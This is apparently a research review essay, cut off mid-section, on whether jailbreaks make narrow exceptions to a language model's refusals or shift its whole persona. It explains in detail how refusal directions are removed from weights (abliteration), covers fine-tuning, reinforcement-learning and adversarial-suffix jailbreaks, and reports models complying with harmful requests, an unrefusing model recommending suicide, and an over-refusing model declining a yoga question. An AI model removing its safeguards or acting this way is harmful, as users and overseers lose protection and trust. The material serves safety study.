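# Are jailbreaks local exceptions or global shifts in a model's persona?

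## What it means for a jailbreak to be local or global

A jailbreak is an input, edit or training step that makes a language model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. The best-known jailbreaks are prompts. Others change the model itself, by training it further or by editing its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it outputs. Researchers usually score a jailbreak by harmful compliance, which is how often the model gives a substantive answer to a harmful request instead of refusing or redirecting.

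That score doesn't show whether a jailbreak is local or global. A jailbreak is a local exception if it changes only the model's refusals, and a global shift if it changes the model's character in a way that also alters its answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Suppose a chat model has just explained how to open someone else's lock. It may be the same assistant with one safeguard disabled, or the attack may have moved it into a different character, one that would also give a lonely person bad advice or describe itself differently when asked. The difference matters to anyone running the model, because a local exception means they have a safeguard to fix, while a global shift is a reason to distrust the model on everything.

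### How a chat model gets a character and learns to refuse

Development starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast collection of human writing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the result as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which is the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. Predicting a novel or a forum argument well requires some grasp of how different people talk and what they want, so the network at this stage, called a base model, can continue a text in many voices.

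Before post-training, a language model can already act as a crude assistant if someone gives it a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant and lets it write the assistant's next line. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early version that used fourteen sample conversations for this. Post-training makes the role permanent, or nearly so. Developers train the model on curated conversations, then use reinforcement learning to make well-scored responses more likely. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a model that is good at predicting what one particular character would say. That character is the Assistant persona, which is helpful and harmless by default. More generally, a persona is any character the model can enact, with traits that show across many topics.

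Models learn to refuse in the same phase. Under the rules OpenAI (2025) publishes for its models, they must obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a "safe completion". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change in training behind that phrase. Older training taught models to comply fully with requests classed as safe and refuse unsafe ones outright. A model trained this way could refuse an openly malicious question but answer the same question worded as an engineering problem. The newer training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a refusal that offers good alternatives can still get a high one. Researchers therefore can't count jailbreaks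 just by checking for refusals, because a general overview of a sensitive subject may be exactly what the developer trained the model to give.

### Activations, directions, projection and steering

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a vector in the space of these activations that tracks some property. A common way to find one is to average the activations over prompts that have the property and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used harmful and harmless prompts to find a refusal direction this way.

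In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, harmful prompts have an average activation of (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation measures how far it lies along r, and is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A new prompt with activation (5, 5) has projection 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The harmful average projects to 6.4 and the harmless one to 1.4, so the new prompt is at the harmful end.

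Projection only measures a direction, while steering adds or removes it as the model runs. Removing r from (5, 5) means subtracting 7 × r, or (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. If the model now answers a request it used to refuse, something along r was helping to cause the refusal. Adding 5 × r to a harmless prompt at (2, 1), whose projection is 2, moves it to (5, 5), where the model may refuse it. Lu and colleagues steer this way at a middle layer, at every token, along a direction that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default Assistant. A weakness of the method is that a direction may carry more than its label suggests, because harmful and harmless prompts can differ in topic and tone as well as in harm.

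### The two hypotheses

On the local view, refusal is a separable mechanism. The network detects that a request is harmful, and a further step turns this into a refusal. The attack disables or bypasses that step and leaves the rest of the Assistant unchanged. Some evidence from inside the models supports this view. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews work that found harmfulness represented at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks weakened refusal but left the representation of harmfulness in place.

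On the global view, the prompt or the training changes which character the model enacts, and the harmful answer is one effect of that change. The best-developed background theory for this view is the persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They hold that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

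In the formal version of *the persona selection model*, pre-training produces a probability distribution over personas, and with it many competing hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example, an input x with an output y, is evidence that makes hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y more probable and the rest less probable. The result is still a distribution after post-training, and the text of a conversation shifts it further.

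The lock-picking case shows how this could work, again with invented numbers. Suppose post-training has left 98% of the weight on a careful Assistant, 1.5% on an obliging one that does whatever anyone asks, and 0.5% on a malicious one. The careful Assistant would answer the lock-picking question 1% of the time, and the other two would answer it 90% of the time. Once the answer appears in the conversation, multiplying each weight by its likelihood and rescaling gives about 35% careful, 49% obliging and 16% malicious.

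The malicious character is now much more likely than before, but the obliging one is still three times as likely as the malicious one, because the answer was equally likely from either. So persona selection does not by itself imply a global shift. An obliging Assistant would help with a fraud and still be kind to a lonely person. Marks and colleagues treat many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests. The effects of that change in character could look almost entirely local.

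Marks and colleagues don't claim that the general idea is new. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) traces it to a view, current since 2022, of language models as simulators of many characters. Shanahan and colleagues set out that view carefully. They compare a chatbot to a player in twenty questions who never settles on an object and only gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. If a user asks the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one. Similarly, the model maintains a set of possible characters, and the conversation can extend or overwrite the description it started from. In their view, a jailbroken chatbot's threats show that the training text contains disagreeable characters and that the model can play them, not that its real self is coming out.

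Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, took the idea much further by conjecturing that training a model into a good character makes the opposite character easy to elicit, and that the model does not switch back afterwards. Nardo argued that a single rude line permanently rules out a polite character, because polite people are never rude, whereas a polite line leaves a rude character possible, because rude people are sometimes polite. The evidence was a set of early conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and stayed hostile. A wiki entry on the *waluigi effect* counts most chatbot jailbreaks as instances of it.

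The claim that the switch is one-way depends on very strong assumptions. In the lock-picking calculation, the careful Assistant would refuse the next harmful request 99% of the time, and the other two characters would refuse it 10% of the time. If the model does refuse, the probability that it is the careful Assistant rises from 35% back to about 84%. The switch is permanent only if the bad character pretends well enough to refuse as reliably as the careful one. Lu and colleagues also found that coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks keep models in their default persona, which is hard to reconcile with Nardo's claim that any long enough conversation ends in collapse.

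Better evidence supports the milder claim that post-training selects from an existing stock of characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits taken from early in pre-training still steered the finished chat model. An attack could therefore plausibly reach other characters, though the finding does not show that any particular attack does. Marks and colleagues also allow for local failures, since they regard meaningless attack strings as exploiting bugs that distort the model's portrayal of the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of their post, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make future models less like personas.

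### Four tests of spread

The two hypotheses predict different behavior beyond the original request. After the model has answered the lock-picking question, a researcher can ask it how to commit fraud, what to do about feeling lonely in a new city, and who it is. The researcher can then delete the attack from the conversation and ask again.

| Test | Question in the example | Prediction if local | Prediction if global |
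|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful requests | How to commit a fraud | Complies if the disabled mechanism covers fraud too | Complies if the new character would |
| Unrelated harmless questions | What to do about loneliness | The same sort of advice as before | Advice or tone changes to suit the new character |
| Self-description and internal persona measures | Who it is | An AI assistant; projections on persona directions barely move | Different traits or identity; projections move |
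| Later turns | The same questions with the attack gone | Refuses again | The character can persist while the remaining text supports it |

The fraud question is the weakest of the four, even though most jailbreak research tests nothing else. If one general mechanism produces refusals, disabling it makes the model comply with every kind of harmful request without changing its character. For example, Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers in a single category and then tested the models on other categories. Harmful compliance averaged about 4.6 on a scale with a maximum of 5, and the main exception was a model trained on privacy violations. Yet models jailbroken by this method in their main experiment still rated harmful requests as violating policy, about as firmly as the original models did.

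The loneliness question is more informative, because a missing refusal cannot explain a cruel answer to someone who asked for nothing harmful. Any long or strange prompt can change a model's tone, so a fair test compares the jailbreak with a harmless prompt of similar length and style, over repeated samples.

A model's self-description is easy to misread. A model told to use a new name will often use it, but it may only be following the instruction. Projections of the model's activations onto persona directions help because they don't depend on what the model writes about itself. However, a shift along these directions isn't enough to identify a jailbreak, since a harmless request to talk like a pirate can also move a model away from its default persona.

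Tests on later turns need the most careful setup. Opening a new conversation removes any prompt-based jailbreak, because the weights never changed. Editing or retraining a model does change the weights, so the jailbreak persists whether it is local or global. The test is informative for prompt-based jailbreaks when someone deletes the attack text and continues the same conversation. Even then, the model's compliant answer remains in the context, and it could lead to more compliance either as evidence about the character or simply as a pattern to continue. A second run that also deletes the answer would show how much of the later compliance depended on it.

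### An attack that works everywhere and a state that carries over

An attack that succeeds on a thousand requests may not have changed anything that lasts. If the attacker attaches the same text to the lock-picking question, the fraud question and all the others, each success may be a separate local exception, and the result shows only that the attack is reusable. A state has carried over if the attacker uses the text once, asks the next question without it, and the model still complies.

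In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a jailbreak carries over to later questions. They attacked 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, all now old, using harmful questions from a standard set of 320. After each attacked question, they asked ten unrelated harmful questions with no attack. Averaged over models, these follow-ups succeeded 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the attack used in the first turn. The follow-ups also drew harmful answers to questions that had resisted attack in the first round, adding another 9% to 12% of the set. Follow-up success rates varied widely between models, from 1–3% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 65–72% for Zephyr, a weakly defended open model.

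Yang and colleagues suggest that a model jailbroken once might become "universally" harmful, but their results support a weaker claim. The attack text and the first answer were still in the conversation when the model read the second question. In roughly 10% of cases on average, the follow-up succeeded after the first attack had failed, so carry-over from a successful jailbreak can't explain those cases. Zephyr might also have answered many of the questions without any attack. Asking each question in a new conversation with no attack would show how much of the effect is carry-over rather than this ordinary weakness. Deleting the attack before the follow-up would show whether the effect lasts once the model can no longer read the attack text.

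### Why the answer can be a matter of degree

Each hypothesis may be true of only some jailbreaks, and only partly true of those. A projection can move a little or a lot, and so can the weight on a persona. A model that is 16% malicious in the sense of the earlier calculation would usually give the lonely person a decent answer and occasionally a nasty one. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant, which leaves room for partial shifts away from it.

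Different prompts also seem to affect the model in different ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an internal feature that they had linked to a misaligned persona. Its peak activation separated jailbreaks that redefine the assistant's character from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a clear difference in how the network represents the two kinds of prompt, but the feature may respond to a villain described in the prompt without the model going on to act like one.

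Jailbreaks that change a model's weights differ in how much they alter its other behaviour. Kabir and Tiganj compared three methods on two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: training on examples of harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers, and editing out the refusal direction. All three brought harmful compliance close to the maximum. Llama's score on a benchmark of science questions fell from 51.8 to 32.5 after training on harmful examples and to 48.6 after reinforcement learning, while the edited model scored 52.2. Personality questionnaires also showed the largest drift after training on harmful examples.

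Kabir and Tiganj also told the jailbroken models to reflect on safety before answering. This cut the harmful compliance score from 5.0 to 1.0 in the Qwen model jailbroken with reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the one trained on harmful examples. For Llama, the drop was practically the same for both methods, from 5.0 to 2.7 with reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 with harmful examples. The Llama results therefore don't support Kabir and Tiganj's conclusion that the two methods differ in general.

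Some of this spread may have nothing to do with character. A model that gets more science questions wrong after harmful training could be malicious, but damage to its abilities is the simpler explanation, and a benchmark score isn't enough to distinguish the two. Checking its answer to the lonely person for unkindness as well as mistakes might be.

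## Removing refusal from the model's weights

A weight edit made only to remove refusal is the most likely case of a purely local jailbreak. The edit requires access to the weights, which anyone can download for open models. If refusal is a separable mechanism, the edited model should explain how to commit fraud but still give a lonely person the same advice as before. Training on harmful answers also removes refusal, but it teaches the model many other things too. Comparing the edit with training helps separate the effects of losing refusal from the effects of the method.

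### How the edit works

The edit comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open chat models, now old, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the instruction and the answer. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They tested every candidate on separate prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added, while otherwise changing the model's output as little as possible.

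Steering can remove this direction while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the weights has exactly the same effect. Each layer adds its output to the activations, and the last step in producing that output is multiplication by a weight matrix W. The edit replaces every such matrix with

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, I is the identity matrix, and rrᵀ projects any vector onto r. The edited matrix produces the same output as before, minus any component along r.

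The earlier two-dimensional example used r = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and receives the input (2, 1). Its output is (2×2 + 1×1, 1×2 + 3×1) = (5, 5), which has projection 7 on r. To edit W, we subtract rrᵀ, which has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), from the identity matrix. The result has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying W on the left by it gives W′, with rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). The same input now produces (0.8, −0.6), which has projection zero on r. Steering reached the same point in the earlier example by subtracting 7 × r from (5, 5).

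The input (1, 1) shows how side effects can arise. The original matrix turns it into (3, 4), which lies entirely along r, so the edited matrix outputs (0, 0). The edit erases any part of the output along r, even if it is unrelated to refusal. It removes one of two dimensions in this example, but only one of thousands in a real model's activations.

### What stayed the same after the edit

Removing the direction cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

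General abilities barely changed. The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.8 on a broad test of knowledge and 90.8 on school mathematics, compared with 79.9 and 91.2 for the original. But accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The largest models of the five families lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

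They also looked at harmless requests and self-description, though only in the smaller Llama 3 and by reading a few samples. On ordinary prompts, such as listing foods native to Mexico, the edited model's answers were nearly indistinguishable from the original's and often identical. When asked which of five requests it should accept, the edited model chose the two harmless ones and rejected the three harmful ones, as the original did, but its reasons made little sense. For instance, it said it would not explain how to make an incendiary weapon because this was a factual question rather than a creative one. The edited model still described the Assistant's rules for what to refuse, although it no longer followed them.

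This is what the local view predicts, but a list of Mexican foods would show little sign of a cruel character even if the model had one. The selection procedure also favored a local result, because Arditi and colleagues preferred directions that changed little else. Still, finding such a direction in all 13 models is informative, because there might not have been one. It means that people can remove refusal without changing much else, though the finding doesn't show how often those who edit models succeed in doing so.

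### More than one direction

Later research disputes the "single direction" of the title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by optimization instead of by subtracting averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left its answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. Each cone contains all the weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights, and every direction in it controls refusal.

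Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers compute their activations from earlier ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened another, perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, and found several. Removing any one of them suppressed refusal to some extent. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more together worked better than removing the direction computed from averages.

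Their method also reduced the damage to TruthfulQA scores by about 40% on average. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 61.1 before any change, 52.8 after the averaged direction was removed and 56.7 after the optimized one was removed. At least part of the original loss therefore came from removing an imprecise direction rather than from losing refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also studied refusals unrelated to harm. They calculated directions from 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person with a body. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them increased refusals in much the same way, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. The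 refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from questions about having a body produced refusals that stressed the model's non-human nature, while safety directions produced warnings about harm and illegality.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Without the main safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. On a shared test set, removing a direction calculated from any one group usually eliminated less than a quarter of refusals, while removing one calculated from a mixture of all the groups eliminated about 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a small core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a subject or style.

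In practice, the extra directions offer little protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that removing one averaged direction still sharply increased harmful compliance in all four models tested. Repeatedly training models to refuse with the known refusal directions removed changed this, so how much refusal depends on one direction is partly a result of training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that refusal had become harder to remove in some but not all families of more recent open models.

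None of this rules out the local view, since a mechanism with several parts can still be separate from the rest of the Assistant. But "removing refusal" is an imprecise description, because two edits that make a model equally compliant with harmful requests may have erased different things, including some of the model's ability to decline for ordinary reasons.

### A harmless task with nothing to refuse

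A few everyday prompts could miss a subtle change in the model's behavior. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for one using a task that the original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove. "Abliteration" is the common name for removing the refusal direction. Each week for 18 weeks, the models used identical briefings to predict whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall. Fafuła collected 21,600 predictions from Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models and from edited versions published by a single outside developer.

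The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also wrote longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the models could predict the market, so the edited models were more inclined to predict a rise without being any better at forecasting.

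These edits changed answers to unrelated, harmless questions, so they were not perfectly local. The change is weaker evidence of a new persona. The extra optimism could come from a more agreeable persona, a possibility Fafuła raises, but it could also arise because removing the direction removed some general caution. A shared new persona would not obviously make one model more confident and the other less. Fafuła compared each edited model only with its original, so the results don't show whether removing an arbitrary direction would have had a similar effect. The study also used only one task and one language, and the developer has not fully published the editing procedure.

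### Three methods with similar harmful compliance

Kabir and Tiganj made the most detailed comparison between editing and training, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides removing the refusal direction, they trained each model in two ways with the same 64 harmful prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce harmful answers written in advance. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers, another model scored them for how far they violated a safety policy, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning might change more of the model for reasons unrelated to character, because it makes the model copy someone else's wording and format, while reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model can already produce.

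All three methods produced near-maximum harmful compliance, but they had very different effects on other tests. The table gives percentages, with Qwen first and Llama second. Higher is better except in the last row.

| Test | Original | Direction removed | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 83.8 / 76.9 | 84.7 / 77.0 | 83.7 / 77.5 | 74.6 / 2.4 |
| Following precise instructions | 68.9 / 60.3 | 69.5 / 60.9 | 66.8 / 60.9 | 24.9 / 23.6 |
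| TruthfulQA | 62.9 / 55.0 | 60.2 / 50.8 | 60.0 / 45.0 | 45.9 / 41.4 |
| Recognizing hateful statements | 83.4 / 84.9 | 68.4 / 83.0 | 82.9 / 76.0 | 58.7 / 43.2 |
| Avoiding social bias | 77.2 / 64.1 | 79.8 / 62.1 | 75.9 / 49.1 | 44.7 / 38.0 |
| Judging virtues and vices | 92.2 / 87.0 | 91.3 / 87.4 | 92.2 / 70.2 | 80.1 / 35.2 |
| Accepting invented things as real | 60.8 / 16.0 | 75.5 / 12.5 | 98.8 / 97.0 | 96.8 / 98.3 |

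The fine-tuned Llama can hardly do school mathematics, and it scored zero on a programming test. Its poor scores on bias and virtue are therefore weak evidence about its character.

The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning kept its mathematical ability but lost 10 points on TruthfulQA, 15 on social bias and almost 17 on virtues and vices. This looks more like a change in values than general damage, although the model also lost between 1 and 6 points on ordinary multiple-choice tests. The same training did not change Qwen's score on virtues and vices. Rewarding harmful answers may worsen a model's character, but it did not do so consistently across these two models.

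Fine-tuning caused the most drift on the personality questionnaires. Reinforcement learning left Qwen's answers close to the original model's on the Big Five traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, but moved them further on the Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Llama's Dark Triad answers also moved noticeably. However, agreeing with most Dark Triad items raises the score, so a model that has learned to go along with anything could score higher without becoming more callous.

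Harmless training can have a similar effect. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models on material such as mathematics problems and found that agreement with dark traits generally rose with more training. Even with matched data and settings, the size of the rise depended on the training objective, and two objectives that constrained learning more tightly produced no significant change. The training method may therefore affect personality scores, but a shift in those scores isn't specific to harmful training.

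Kabir and Tiganj did not match their two training methods in this way. Fine-tuning used a learning rate 100 times higher. It also needed extra training to approach the compliance of the reinforcement-learned models, which damaged the fine-tuned models further. They acknowledge that some of the difference may come from these settings. Both models are also small, and they report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so any one of these gaps could be specific to a single run.

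Whether the three versions of Llama appear equally harmful depends on the test. On a second set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned version complied 46% of the time, compared with 78% for the edited version and 81% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. A checker found that about a third of the fine-tuned version's compliant answers were not valid answers to the request.

### Recognizing harm and acting on it

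The three methods also differed in whether the models could still identify a harmful request. Kabir and Tiganj asked each model to rate requests rather than answer them, scoring how far each one violated policy, how firmly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. The models trained with reinforcement learning gave ratings close to the original models'. Direction removal left Llama's ratings near the maximum and lowered Qwen's somewhat, while the ratings from both fine-tuned models collapsed.

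A model that rates a request as harmful and then answers it still knows some of what the Assistant knows but doesn't act on it as the Assistant would. This fits a local failure and agrees with the earlier evidence that networks represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It doesn't rule out a change of character, because a malicious character could also know which requests violate a policy.

Kabir and Tiganj argued that this surviving knowledge explains why the reinforcement-learned models responded to an instruction to reflect on safety, and that the fine-tuned models were "unresponsive" because they had lost it. In the scores given earlier, that contrast holds only for Qwen. The fine-tuned Llama responded at least as strongly as the reinforcement-learned one, although its ratings of harm had collapsed. The fine-tuned model may have been too damaged to produce a useful harmful answer to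 a longer prompt, in which case its lower score would not reflect restraint.

The models' descriptions of themselves did not help distinguish the methods. In the sample answers that Kabir and Tiganj print, the Qwen models jailbroken by weight editing and by reinforcement learning denied being more willing than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests. The corresponding Llama models said they were more willing, but so did the original Llama, which had not been jailbroken. These answers therefore would not have reliably shown which models were jailbroken.

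### Putting the refusal direction back

If the damage is confined to one direction, restoring that direction should restore refusal. Kabir and Tiganj tested this by running the original and jailbroken models on the same prompt and measuring each activation's projection on the original refusal direction. They then moved the jailbroken model's activation along that direction until the two projections matched, leaving everything else unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the edited activation (0.8, −0.6) has projection 0 and the original has projection 7. Adding 7 × r gives (5, 5), which fully restores the original activation.

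In both Qwen and Llama, the repair worked well on the models with the direction removed, only partly on the models trained with reinforcement learning, and not at all on the fine-tuned ones. The first result is less informative than the other two because the repair reverses the edit, so success is close to guaranteed. Reinforcement learning had preserved much of the original difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction. This suggests that the signal was still there but had less influence on the answer, so restoring its full strength could have only a limited effect.

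A broader comparison of activations gave a similar ordering. Kabir and Tiganj measured whether prompts that were close together inside the original model stayed close together inside the jailbroken one. The reinforcement-learned models resembled the originals most, differing mainly in later layers, and the fine-tuned models resembled them least. The effect of direction removal varied, with divergence starting much earlier in Llama than in Qwen. These measures show how much a network has changed, but not whether its character has changed. A large change from fine-tuning could reflect a change in the model's personality, its writing style or its ability to do arithmetic.

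### From eight examples to sixteen kinds of harm

The small amount of training needed is the strongest sign that the effect is broad. In the cross-category experiment mentioned earlier, Kabir and Tiganj trained each version on eight examples from one category of harm, and the models then generally complied with harmful requests across 16 categories. They were only slightly more compliant in the category they had trained on. Internally, versions trained on different categories resembled each other more than they resembled the original model.

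Both views can explain this. The eight rewarded answers may have raised the probability of an Assistant that helps with anything, or they may have weakened refusal features that all harmful requests share.

Direction removal gives a reason to prefer the second explanation. Finding the direction requires harmful prompts, but the model is never rewarded for harmful answers or shown any to imitate. It therefore has no evidence of a new character to learn from, yet it still complies with many kinds of harmful request. So broad compliance after reinforcement learning doesn't require a new character either. The similarity between the trained versions also fits both explanations, since models that have all lost refusal should resemble each other whatever their character.

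The last row of the table is better evidence for a change of character. It shows how often the model answers questions about things that don't exist as if they were real. These questions are harmless, yet after reinforcement learning Llama did this 97% of the time, up from 16%. Someone asking about a nonexistent medicine would be likely to get a confident description of it. The obliging Assistant in the lock-picking example might behave the same way, because it says yes to everyone without wishing anyone harm.

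Accepting invented things could also be part of a wider loss of refusal, because admitting that one has never heard of something is a way of declining to answer. Kabir and Tiganj tried to correct the acceptance of invented things with 50 more training steps that rewarded models for acknowledging their limits. Llama's acceptance rate fell to 2%, but its harmful compliance on the second set of requests only fell from 81% to 76%. Qwen's acceptance rate fell less, from 99% to 79%, and its harmful compliance hardly changed. If one indiscriminately obliging character caused both problems, correcting one should have done more to correct the other. The models could still have the persona of an Assistant that is honest about its limits but helps with anything, and these tests can't distinguish that from an Assistant that has simply lost the ability to refuse harmful requests.

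### A model that never learned to refuse

All these comparisons use models that could refuse before that ability was removed. For a different comparison, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the model's post-training data, then used reinforcement learning to make it answer every query. If a lack of refusal were enough to produce a malicious character, this model should have one.

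A model with refusal removed from its weights gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time on 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers found no general misalignment, and the bad answers were concentrated in a few areas. But in about half of them, the model recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems. Most of the others were unprovoked insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

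This is the loneliness question from the four tests of spread, and the model sometimes failed it in the worst possible way. A missing refusal can't explain such a failure. The researchers attribute the failures to the helpful-only training, which had taught the model to answer requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. The model may have learned to produce such material and then produced it in conversations that only resembled those requests. That would be a narrower fault than a malicious character, though just as dangerous to the person asking.

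Fine-tuning this model on harmless answers written by people raised its misalignment score as much as threefold, but the misaligned answers were still mostly of the same few kinds. Fine-tuning it on deliberately bad advice instead produced misaligned answers across the whole set of questions.

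## Attack strings that carry no meaning

Most attackers can't edit or retrain the model they want to jailbreak, so they work through the prompt. One kind of attack uses an automated search to find a string that, when added to a harmful request, may get the model to comply where it would otherwise refuse. The string looks like a jumble of words, code and punctuation. It doesn't describe a villain or show an assistant breaking its rules, so it isn't obvious why it would change the character the model plays. That makes these attacks a hard case for any theory that explains a chat model's behavior by its character.

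### One string for many requests and models

The best-known paper on these strings, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has their two most worrying properties in its title. A universal string works on many requests, so an attacker can reuse it without searching again. A transferable string also works on models other than the ones used to find it, so an attacker could search on an open model and try the result on a private one.

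*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similarities in how the models represent text. It also shows that a single measurement can be unreliable. For nearly one in five prompts, the scores of ten repeated answers ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest.

Machine-found strings were much less effective in later tests on some open models. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) included them as a baseline on two sets of harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the strings succeeded 14% and 4% of the time, compared with 2% on both sets with no attack. On Qwen2.5 7B, they succeeded 12% and 4% of the time, no better than the 18% and 4% with no attack. An attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language succeeded 52% and 34% of the time on the Llama model. These are small models from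 2024, and researchers don't always put much effort into a baseline, so the figures are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

### The persona selection model's reply

Marks and colleagues accept that these strings appear to conflict with their theory. They doubt that the network predicts the Assistant will be more compliant with people who type gibberish. They suggest instead that the string exploits a bug in the network, which makes the answer likely to begin with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here are the instructions". The network then infers from this opening that the Assistant is complying, and continues accordingly. On this account, the network is still portraying the Assistant, but badly, as a drunk author might write a character badly.

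They treat other strange mistakes similarly. Suppose a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Or the number may have nothing to do with the character, perhaps because it is part of a coded message to the reader. Marks and colleagues would count only this last case as evidence against their theory.

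The second step assumes that, even with the string present, some characters are more likely than others to open with "Sure". Suppose instead that, in the lock-picking example, the string makes the careful, obliging and malicious characters all open that way 90% of the time. The opening would then give no evidence about which character is speaking, so the careful Assistant should keep its initial 98% of the weight. It would probably stop partway through and refuse.

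The answer continues only if the model treats the opening as the Assistant's own choice and ignores the string's part in producing it. The weight on the careful Assistant then falls to about 35%, as it did before. On this account, the words the string produces might select a character, though the string itself does not.

### Safety training that fades after the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence that the opening matters this much in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Llama 2 7B began its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but this fell to 2.1% when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the Gemma 7B base model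 from 85.4% to 1.0%.

They also measured how far safety training had changed the model at each point in a harmful answer. At every token, they compared the trained model's probabilities for the next word, p, with the base model's, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

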